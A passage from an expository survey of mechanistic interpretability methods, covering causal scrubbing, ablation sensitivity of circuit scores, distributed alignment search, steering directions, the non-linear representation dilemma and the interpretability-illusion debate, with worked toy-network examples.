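5. Compute the output from this patchwork. Repeat many times and compare the average performance with that of the intact network.

Resampling C tests whether the rest of the network matters, as an ordinary sufficiency test does. The swaps for A, B and D test whether inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis are also equivalent for the network.

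Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. On a scale where the intact network scores 100% and shuffling the correct labels scores 0%, two partial versions of their hypothesis recovered 88% and 84%. The full hypothesis, which allowed more swaps and combined as many as 51 inputs in a single run, recovered 72%. Redwood also tested the standard account of induction heads, which help a model predict B after A when "A B" has already appeared in the text. That account recovered only 35%. Several amendments, mostly extra routes for information, raised the score to 86%.

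A bad explanation can pass even this test. The test can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, and it may give a better score to a hypothesis that ignores a mechanism for suppressing the answer. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field. He thought explanations scored badly because they were poor. Another commenter replied that the method had worked well on toy models, where an explanation of modular arithmetic held up.

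In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) came closer with networks built to be easy to explain. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the parameters to be zero. One resulting circuit, which chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. The circuits were sufficient under mean ablation, which fixes the supposedly irrelevant nodes at their means. However, the researchers acknowledge that the circuits fall short of full causal scrubbing, and that resampling those nodes was a much harder test.

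Gao and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that pushing a network away from its normal values should hurt performance far more often than it helps. The OR network with a high threshold is a counterexample, since fixing h₂ at its mean hides that its value matters. But they also ablate the circuit alone and confirm that performance collapses. This second check would reveal the problem, because ablating h₁ alone wouldn't make performance collapse.

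### Scores that move with the ablation

These choices can greatly change a real circuit's score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit with several reasonable variations of the method. They used either means or resampled values, ablated heads either at every token position or only at positions outside the circuit, and ablated either components or the connections between them. The original score was 87%, but the retests gave scores from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best matched the published hypothesis had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the correct name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did.

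The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and it was higher when researchers calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged than when they averaged before calculating a percentage. Scores for individual sentences varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the original D is close to zero. A circuit can match the model on average by overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others.

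In a different circuit, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, mean-ablating the entire model gave about 33% accuracy, the rate for guessing among three sports. Resampling gave 0%, both for the fully ablated model and for the circuit. The replacement values always came from a player of a different sport, so they pointed to a wrong answer. (The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, and had not presented it as the whole mechanism.)

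Most newer work accepts this sensitivity to the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains models so that fewer connections carry a behaviour, and holds the ablation method fixed whenever it compares circuit sizes. Its circuits for completing a function's documentation pass when ablated activations are replaced with values from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, the circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports how the effects of fixed sets of heads change under removal and under patching in both directions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resampling and compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all of its random sets, which shows that not just any set of that size would do. *Hypothesis Testing the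 Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal statistical tests to six published circuits.

Some results barely depend on what replaces the ablated activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how much removing a circuit reduced the accuracy of five models on six tasks. The losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learns from examples to give sums that are one too high. Ablating a few heads made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each case.

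Both of these experiments removed a circuit and kept the rest, so they tested necessity. A sufficiency test for a small circuit has to ablate nearly everything else. *Circuit Condensation* found that circuits that withstand a change of method generally keep most of the network's connections, which is consistent with sensitivity to the method growing as more of the network is ablated. If this holds generally, the smallest circuits will have the least trustworthy sufficiency scores, which is a problem for a standard that also requires minimality.

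### Different questions or unstable answers?

Miller and colleagues argue that different ablations suit different questions, not that the scores are meaningless. In their words, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." A researcher can use zero ablation to find the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, or take that for granted and use a mean over sentences with other names to find the mechanism that selects the name.

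Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program instead of training it. At each point in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string of that length. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resampling, which preserves that information. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the true circuit while searching by resampling, and its three search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, and searched over connections throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

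But the argument doesn't justify every change in the score. A mean over a few sentences and a mean over a hundred estimate the same quantity, so if the score depends on the number of sentences, the cause is poor measurement rather than a new question. In the OR network, the result of mean ablation depends on a threshold that has no effect on ordinary behaviour, so it is hard to say what question about that behaviour the result could help answer.

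The contrast between zero and resampling in the OR network is more informative because it separates two claims that "sufficient" can express. It is true that h₁ can produce the right output when h₂ is set to zero, but this doesn't mean that h₂ carries no information relevant to the output. Resampling shows that it does, by giving h₂ a bit that may contradict h₁. Redwood Research prefers resampling because researchers who call a part unimportant usually mean that it carries no relevant information. An explanation that names only h₁ seems to imply this about h₂, so resampling is the fairer test of the explanation, while a constant replacement tests only what h₁ could do by itself.

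## Control through a representation

A test of controllability changes only the representation, so it needs a prediction, G(x, v), of what the network will then do. Researchers usually take this prediction from a simple algorithm that they think the network follows, because running the network itself to get it would make the test trivial.

### Predictions from an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. One of its test cases is a task with four items, where the answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. One algorithm for this computes V₁ (whether the first pair matches) and V₂ (whether the second pair matches), then answers "yes" if V₁ and V₂ are equal.

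The algorithm also predicts the results of interventions. Take the base input 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source input 1, 0, 0, 0. Each has one matching pair and one mismatched pair, so the output for both is "no". But if V₁ takes its value from the source while V₂ keeps its value from the base, neither pair matches, and the algorithm outputs "yes". If a network follows this algorithm, copying the part of its state that carries V₁ from the source run into the base run should also change its output from "no" to "yes".

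*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a small hand-built network that passes this test. Two of its units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Both units output 0 if the first two items match, and otherwise exactly one outputs 1. The two units carry V₁, and copying their values from the source run into the base run changes the answer to "yes".

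Networks that learn from data rarely keep each variable in its own set of units. In one network trained on the task, researchers found no set of units that carried V₁ or V₂, but found a match after rotating the axes of the state space. This required an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the state h as a new list of the same length, in which certain entries stand for V₁. To intervene, a researcher computes φ(h) for the base and the source, copies V₁'s entries from the source into the base, converts the result back with φ⁻¹, and runs the later layers.

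The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Let Net(b, s) be the network's top answer on base b after the researcher copies V's entries from source s, and let Alg(b, s) be the algorithm's answer on b when V takes its value from s. Over N pairs,

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Net(bᵢ, sᵢ) = Alg(bᵢ, sᵢ)],

where 1[...] is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 1 means that the algorithm predicted every result. This is still weaker than full controllability, because it ignores how far the top answer is ahead of the others and tests only values of V that some real input produces.

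### Distributed alignment search

A researcher has to find the alignment map before testing it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), which they credit to Atticus Geiger and others. In its usual form the map is a rotation, so the search is for a few directions that carry V:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables V, a layer of the network, and the number k of dimensions that should hold V.
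2. Start with k random directions r₁, ..., rₖ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.
3. Draw a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base with V set to its value from the source, and record the answer as the target.
4. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, giving states h_b and h_s. Move the base state so that it extends as far along each direction as the source state does: h′ = h_b + Σⱼ (rⱼ · h_s − rⱼ · h_b) rⱼ.
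5. Run the remaining layers from h′. Adjust the directions slightly to make the target answer more probable, and leave the network's own parameters unchanged.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over many pairs, then measure IIA on new pairs.

Suppose the state has only two entries, with h_b = (1, 2), h_s = (3, 1) and a single direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The component along r is 2.2 for the base and 2.6 for the source, so h′ = (1, 2) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 2.32). The new state matches the source along r and the base along the perpendicular direction.

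DAS searches for directions that give a high IIA, so a high IIA is weaker evidence for them than it would be for directions chosen in some other way. Testing on new pairs guards against overfitting to the old pairs, but it doesn't rule out directions that work through pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs.

### Control with one to four directions

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used DAS to study how language models keep apart what is true in reality and what is true in a painting, a belief or a memory. A typical prompt states that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and then mentions the cup again. The researchers looked for a subspace at that last mention that determines which of the two colours the model gives. In Qwen2.5-3B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they copied different components of the state and counted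 how often the model switched to the painting's colour:

| Component copied at layer 34 | Switched to the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| One hand-built direction | 58.3% |
| One learned direction | 88.3% |
| Two learned directions | 96.7% |
| Four, eight or sixteen learned directions | 100% |

The hand-built direction was the difference between the average state for paintings and the average state for reality, a common way to build a steering direction. Over three runs, it averaged 59%, about the same as a random direction (56%), while a single learned direction averaged 96%. In two models from other families, one learned direction gave complete control, though Steele and colleagues ran each of those tests only once.

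Steele and colleagues attribute the random direction's surprisingly high score to leakage, in which copying along almost any direction also copies some of the painting's colour. They therefore count only the margin above this score, which is 30 points for one learned direction and 42 for four. Comparing a method with a single random direction can also mislead. When they added the hand-built direction to the state instead of copying along it, the model switched 48% of the time, while the rates for twenty random directions of the same length ranged from 16% to 58%.

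Success on new prompts of the same type could still reflect a flexible search. A harder test is to train a subspace on one type of prompt, such as "if things were different", and apply it unchanged to another, such as "Alice believes". The average transfer in the three models was 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the subspace's effect on the type of prompt it was trained on. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the level that would count as a shared mechanism. Some individual runs in two of the models fell just below 0.7, so the sharing is substantial but incomplete.

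Another of their experiments shows that a subspace can control one output without controlling a related one. They gave Qwen a colour and a sorting rule, under which blue and green items go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the colour the model reported did so every time, but never changed who received the item. A subspace trained to change the recipient always did so, and changed the reported colour 32% of the time. Calling the first subspace "the model's representation of the colour" would wrongly imply that changing it also changes the recipient. That explanation would pass a controllability test if the task family contained only colour reports, but fail if it also included the sorting rule. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace changed the recipient 49% of the time.

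### Steering without erasing

A direction can also control a network's output when the network doesn't depend on that direction. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for directions that determine which language a model writes in. For each layer, Srivastav took the internal states for thousands of translated sentence pairs, found the main directions in which they varied, and chose the one that best separated the two languages. Pushing Qwen 3.5-2B's internal state along this direction at layer 18 made it write Chinese instead of English, with 99.4% of characters in Chinese script, compared with 2.7% for a push of the same size in a random direction.

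When the model was already writing in Chinese, 89.0% of its characters were Chinese. Removing the direction in an early or middle layer barely changed that share, but removing it in layer 24, the last, cut it to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the direction is a useful part of a representation of language that may be spread more widely. *Beyond Accuracy* reports a failed attempt to erase language, which fits this conclusion.

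A two-unit network shows how this can happen. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are both +1 for Chinese and −1 for English, and the network writes Chinese if h₁ + h₂ is positive and English if it is negative. Setting h₁ to 0 doesn't change the output language, because h₂ still determines it. With h₂ at −1, raising h₁ to its ordinary Chinese value of +1 gives only a tie. But setting h₁ to +5 produces Chinese whether h₂ is +1 or −1, even though h₁ is only one of the two copies of the language signal. The push at layer 18 was also large, at five times the average difference between the languages. But smaller pushes worked in other settings, and at layer 20 a push equal to the average difference turned Spanish output into Chinese.

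Strong pushes also had side effects. On 200 multiple-choice science questions, the unmodified model scored 92.0%. A moderate push made it reason in Chinese on 98% of the questions and lowered its score to 80.5%, mostly because of formatting errors in its answers. A strong push produced Chinese every time but no valid answers. If the explanation predicts only the language of the output, the strong push counts as perfect control. G therefore needs to specify what should stay the same as well as what should change.

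### Why some directions fail to steer

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, ask why a direction associated with a concept may have little effect on the output. They measure a concept by q, the total probability that the model gives to tokens expressing it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Suppose a small push to the internal state changes the logit of token i by δᵢ. The token's probability pᵢ then changes by about pᵢ(δᵢ − δ̄), where δ̄ is the average of the δs weighted by probability. Let cᵢ be 1 if token i expresses the concept and 0 otherwise. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

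Δq ≈ Σᵢ cᵢ pᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄) = Cov(c, δ) = SD(δ) × SD(c) × Corr(c, δ),

where the covariance, standard deviations (SD) and correlation all weight tokens by their probability. Each factor has a plain meaning:

- **Capacity, SD(δ):** how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. In the four language models tested, most of the sensitivity lay in a few dozen directions, about 1% of the dimensions available.
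- **Responsiveness, SD(c):** how much room the context leaves for the concept. It equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.03 when q is 0.1%. When pushes were mild enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the likeliest 2.5%.
- **Alignment, Corr(c, δ):** whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. The best direction for a concept in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another.

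For very small pushes, the formula follows from calculus. To test whether it also helps predict the effects of larger ones, Shafran and Geva pushed models towards 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of web text. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the push could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

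In one example, the model is told that box A is blue and box B is green, then asked for the colour of box A. According to the formula, a push towards "green" has 3.2 times as much effect at the earlier word "green" as at the last word. Capacity is highest at the last word, but alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word.

The same analysis helps explain why probes make poor steering tools. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with high capacity, steering scores improved by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on which of the four models was tested, while concept-detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently get some of their information from directions that have little effect on later layers.

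The alignment results are a problem for controllability, which requires an explanation to work for every input in the task family. A fixed subspace may meet this requirement on short, templated sentences, as in the mental-spaces experiments. On varied text, the researcher may need an alignment map that changes with the context, but such a flexible map creates a different problem.

### When the map can be anything

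Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map may be any reversible function at each layer, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that would make the network give it.
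4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own, with at least one left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are easy to meet. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random parameters satisfies the second with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

The proof can be sketched with a layer that has two entries, one to carry V and one left over. If the inputs are numbered, φ can rewrite the state for input n as (n, n), because every input has its own state. The first entry then carries V, whatever V is, because n determines V's value.

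Suppose a researcher copies the first entry from input 7 into a run on input 4. The result is (7, 4), which no ordinary run produces, so the researcher can choose which state φ⁻¹ translates it into. The algorithm predicts some answer for base 4 and source 7, and by the third condition there is a state that makes the network give that answer. The researcher defines φ⁻¹ to send (7, 4) to that state, and does the same for every other such pair. Each pair can have its own state, because each answer has a continuous region of states and the pairs are countable. IIA is then 1, but only because φ works as a lookup table of the right answers. The full proof builds such a map layer by layer for algorithms with many variables.

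Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem decades ago, arguing that physical systems trivially implement computations if implementation is defined loosely enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the theorem as a stronger version of their argument, since it holds even when the definition requires the system to respond correctly to interventions.

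Such a map could exist but be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can represent far more complicated maps. On the task with two pairs of items, they reached an IIA of over 80% in a small network with random parameters, where guessing would give about 50%. They also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, using an algorithm with one variable that records whether the names come in the order "A and B ... A gave to" or "A and B ... B gave to". IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size tested. These untrained models can't do the task, which violates the fifth condition, so the results go beyond what the theorem covers.

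More powerful maps also removed differences seen with simpler ones. In a network trained on the two-pair task, rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept V₁ and V₂. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. For one algorithm, IIA stayed around 50% with every map. That algorithm stored a copy of the first item, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible networks were too small to align it.

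The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of choosing which maps to allow between a network's internal states and an algorithm's variables. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume in advance how the network stores information and may miss anything it stores differently, but if they allow any map, they can confirm any algorithm. Between these extremes, nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

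### Replies to the theorem

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that even a contrived map gives a researcher control in principle, and that this counts as implementing the algorithm, but denies that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. It also describes the maps as strikingly hard to learn, but this is true only of maps for the algorithm that copies the first item. The more promising replies restrict the map, require it to generalise, or tie it to what the rest of the system can use.

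Restricting the map can rule out questionable alignments. Consider a circuit for the two-pair task that computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and then computes the final answer D₂ directly from all four items. It never computes V₂, whether the second pair matches. But V₂ is "yes" exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree, so a map can rewrite (D₁, D₂) as (V₁, V₂) and align the circuit with the original algorithm. Many people would deny that the circuit follows that algorithm. Requiring the map to be linear rules out this alignment, because V₂ is not a linear function of D₁ and D₂.

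The Pythia results also favour linear maps. In the largest model, linear IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training. But linear IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can perform part of the task itself. Such methods have also scored above chance on random networks, and several algorithms can fit the same small network.

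Allowing only linear maps can also miss representations that a network uses. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear map captures, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the symbol's position. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of this for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable starting point for language models, but a researcher who uses only linear maps can't find out whether they are enough.

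An alignment map that captures what a network does should keep working on new kinds of input, so it should be tested on them. Similarly, a child who solves the two-pair task by comparing each pair should be able to use the same method when arrows replace faces. Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear maps passed an ordinary test on new sentences but failed when the sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

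This reply works well against maps that have memorised their training data. It doesn't refute the theorem, because a perfect lookup table also exists for the larger set of inputs that includes the new names. It changes the question from whether some map exists to whether a map learned on one set of inputs predicts the results on another. That is a better question for someone who wants explanations to support predictions. But if the map fails to predict those results, the failure is hard to interpret. The map may have been a lookup table, the researcher may have had too little data to learn the right one, or the network may handle the new names differently.

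**One proposal is to tie the map to what the system can use.** In the lookup construction, the later layers give the right answer from the state for (7, 4) only because the researcher picked that state for its answer. No input puts the network in that state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that an algorithm is a better guide to behaviour on new inputs when the representations that carry it are "native to how the system works". This addresses the main problem with the lookup table, but the paper gives no test for being native and says the right restrictions are likely to differ between kinds of system.

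High capacity can't serve as the test, because the lookup table's states can change the output as much as desired. Transfer between tasks is better evidence. The mental-spaces subspace, which was trained with DAS on hypotheticals, also controls beliefs, and there is no reason to expect this unless the model uses something similar for both. Steele and colleagues cite this result, along with their linear map and random baselines, in response to the theorem. A more direct check would be to compare the states an intervention creates with those the network enters without intervention.

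## Mediation in ordinary runs

An experimenter can fully control an output by changing a representation even when the network normally produces that output by other means. Natural mediation is meant to exclude such cases by requiring that the input's effect pass through the representation in ordinary runs.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Here the cause is a switch from a base input b to a source input s, and r(b) and r(s) are R's ordinary values on each. The method defines three quantities:

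- **Total effect:** D(s) − D(b), the change when the whole input switches.
- **Indirect effect:** D(b; R = r(s)) − D(b), the change when only R switches.
- **Direct effect:** D(s; R = r(b)) − D(b), the change when everything except R switches.

Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. In the OR network, where h₁ and h₂ both copy the bit x, suppose R is h₁ and x switches from 0 to 1. The total effect on the output is 1. Setting h₁ to 1 in the base run turns the output on, so the indirect effect is 1. Setting h₁ to 0 in the source run leaves the output on because h₂ is still 1, so the direct effect is also 1. When x switches from 1 to 0 instead, the total effect is −1 and the indirect effect is 0. The unit h₁ therefore passes the mediation test on one pair and fails it when the pair is reversed, which is a good reason to include both orders in the task family.

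The word "natural" refers to the copied value, r(s), which the network computes by itself on a real input. In the two-unit language network, switching the input from English to Chinese raises h₁ + h₂ from −2 to 2, a total effect of 4. Copying only h₁'s Chinese value into the English run raises the sum to 0, so h₁ carries half the effect. Setting h₁ to +5 raises the sum to 4, but no input gives h₁ that value, so the result isn't evidence of what h₁ carries in ordinary runs.

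Forced and natural effects can be compared only if they concern the same part of the state. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked models that process images and text whether a photo showed a person such as a male nurse, then swapped the gender in the question. While a model processed the swapped question, they replaced one layer's state with a mixture that was 40% its state from the original question. At the last language layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this shifted the answer by 65% of the total effect. But they report that the natural indirect effect, estimated without intervening, was close to zero, and conclude that the model can represent gender information without using it.

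That conclusion is poorly supported. The replacement changed a whole layer, while the natural estimate used only one number from it, the state's extent along its main direction of variation. If later layers use other parts of the state, the estimate will be near zero however much of the effect passes through the layer. The paper's main tables also contradict its text, listing natural effects that mostly match the forced ones. They also attribute about a third of the effect to LLaVA's vision layers, which process only the photo and so should not change with the question.

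### A pathway that ordinary runs never use

Even when R takes a natural value, the whole state may be one that no input produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x). The network outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x.

The first unit is disconnected. It varies with the input, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is dormant. It could change the output, but it is 0 in every ordinary run. The third carries x to the output.

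With x = 1 as the base and x = 3 as the source, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). We copy the source state's component along the unit vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 into the base state. This component is 3/√2 in the source and 1/√2 in the base, so the copy adds (2/√2)v = (1, 1, 0) to the base state. The new state is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

This is the correct answer for x = 3, but the third unit still holds 1. The increase came entirely from the second unit. Copying along other directions shows how this fits with the true effect:

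| Direction copied | New state | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | +2 |
| (1, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 3) | 3 | +2 |
| Whole state | (3, 0, 3) | 3 | +2 |

The three directions are at right angles and together span the space, so their contributions add up to the effect of the whole state: 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. When the input itself changes from 1 to 3, the contributions of (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) cancel, because the second unit stays at 0. Copying along (1, 1, 0) alone leaves out the contribution that would cancel it.

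This is a problem for the mediation formula in the combined standard. The direction (1, 1, 0) passes because its indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs. The network does produce the copied value, but the combination of that value with the rest of the state is unnatural. The formula doesn't fully capture the condition it is meant to express, so a researcher also has to check what the intervention does to the rest of the network.

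### Illusion or latent structure

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads send a signal to ignore the first or the second name, depending on where the repeated name appeared. If a sentence begins "Mary and John" and John is the repeated name, the signal is to ignore the second name. Copying that signal into a sentence that begins "John and Mary" should make the model wrongly choose John.

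They used DAS to learn one direction for this signal in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The scores below show how much of D, the preference for the right name, each copy removed. A score above 100% means that the preference has, on average, switched to the wrong name.

| What was copied | In the layer-8 MLP | In the residual stream |
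|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units, but at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity are disconnected, meaning that they have no effect on the MLP's output. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions destroyed most of its effect, even though that part can't influence the output by itself. (In the residual stream, "disconnected" means having no effect on the three main name-mover heads.) Overfitting to particular sentences can't explain the result, because the test used new names, objects and templates. When the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, there was a direction with an even stronger effect.

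Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as a faithful representation of the signal. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it is very similar to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. But it would fail the mediation formula on these pairs. Changing the order of the names doesn't change the right answer, so the total effect is about zero, while the indirect effect is large. The signal and the order of the names normally change together and compensate for each other. An explanation can satisfy the formula here only if R includes both.

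They also found the pattern in factual recall. Copying one direction in an MLP could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although copying the whole MLP had a negligible effect. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

The MLP might instead contain two real representations of the signal that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. They argue that almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

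Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can qualify as illusions under this definition, so a test for illusions could reject explanations that its proponents accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They would regard any case that did hold up as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

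The three-unit network shows how a good explanation can meet the definition. Its third unit, which carries the input to the output, can be written as

(0, 0, 1) = ⅓(1, −1, 2) + ⅓(−1, 1, 1).

Moving the state along (1, −1, 2) never changes the output, because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. The direction (−1, 1, 1) is inactive in every ordinary run, because −x + 0 + x = 0. So the third unit's direction is the sum of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues concede that after a suitable rotation of the axes, (1, 1, 0) looks like the faithful direction in this network. They reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the activity of an MLP with that of other components, despite much evidence that these components have different functions.

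The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "illusion". For Makelov and colleagues, it is a false belief about where the network keeps a variable when nobody intervenes. For Wu and colleagues, a direction that reliably controls the output can reveal something real about the network's causal structure, even if that structure is normally latent. They can both be right about the same direction, but natural mediation concerns ordinary runs. For those runs, the strongest evidence about the layer-8 MLP is the −8% result from copying all of it, because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides the state into directions.

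### The whole state as a reference

Patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state that contains it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask whether the network or the training method is responsible for the excess. They use whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no training and copies everything the network computes at the same place. They call a learned effect inflated if it exceeds this reference.

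To see how a part can exceed the whole, let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the state moves in each direction. Copying along a direction d of length 1 moves the state by (d · Δ)d. The output then changes by about

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ),

while copying the whole state changes it by about w · Δ. Adding up e(d) over any set of perpendicular directions that spans the space gives exactly w · Δ. The approximation is "first-order", meaning that it ignores any curvature in how the output responds, and it is exact for the three-unit network. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back.

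For a single pair, the largest effect of any direction is

½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|),

where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the two vectors. The direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ. In the three-unit network, Δ = (2, 0, 2) and w = (0, 2, 1), so the whole state has an effect of 2, while the best direction has an effect of about 4.16. Copying along that direction, roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), gives an output of 5.16 when the correct answer is 3.

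If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the best direction exceeds the whole state by a factor of ½(1 + 1/cos θ). This factor is large when most of the change in the state does not affect the output. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured θ in the network's last state before the output. The median angle was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

The training objective determines how much of this range a method uses. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer even after the patched network favours that answer more strongly than it would on the source input. Copying the entire last state has exactly the total effect, T, so any excess there is easy to measure. Across 14 models and 90 tasks, DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. The median effect ranged from 1.64 T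 to 3.00 T across models. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same directions but penalised any departure from T, the learned effect was typically within 3.0% of T.

Another possible explanation is that the whole state carries a second feature that works against the answer. Some published tests of grammatical number, for example, replace "minister" with "senators", which changes the noun as well as its number. But on pairs that changed only the number, the median effect of DAS was still between 1.20 T and 2.14 T. Testing on new sentences doesn't remove the excess either, because a direction can push all sentences too far in the same way.

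Earlier in the network, any one place usually carries only part of the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied how Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, processes the film review prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". They switched the review between positive and negative and measured each effect as a multiple of T. For the whole state, they used the larger of its effect when copied alone and the effect it added when one other part of the sentence was also copied.

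| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "cherished", the learned direction works mainly by making later positions attend more to that word. Holding the attention weights at their values from the base run removes almost all of the direction's advantage. In the last state, fixing the weights makes no difference because attention has already been applied.

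In six small models, DAS also had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.04 T. A map of where learned directions succeed can therefore include places that the network doesn't measurably use for the task.

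Training a direction towards T doesn't solve the problem at these earlier places, because most of them transmit less than T. Directions trained this way still had effects larger than the whole state's, by a median of 0.09 T. Directions trained towards the whole state's effect came close to matching it, and so did an untrained direction, the difference between the average states for the two kinds of input.

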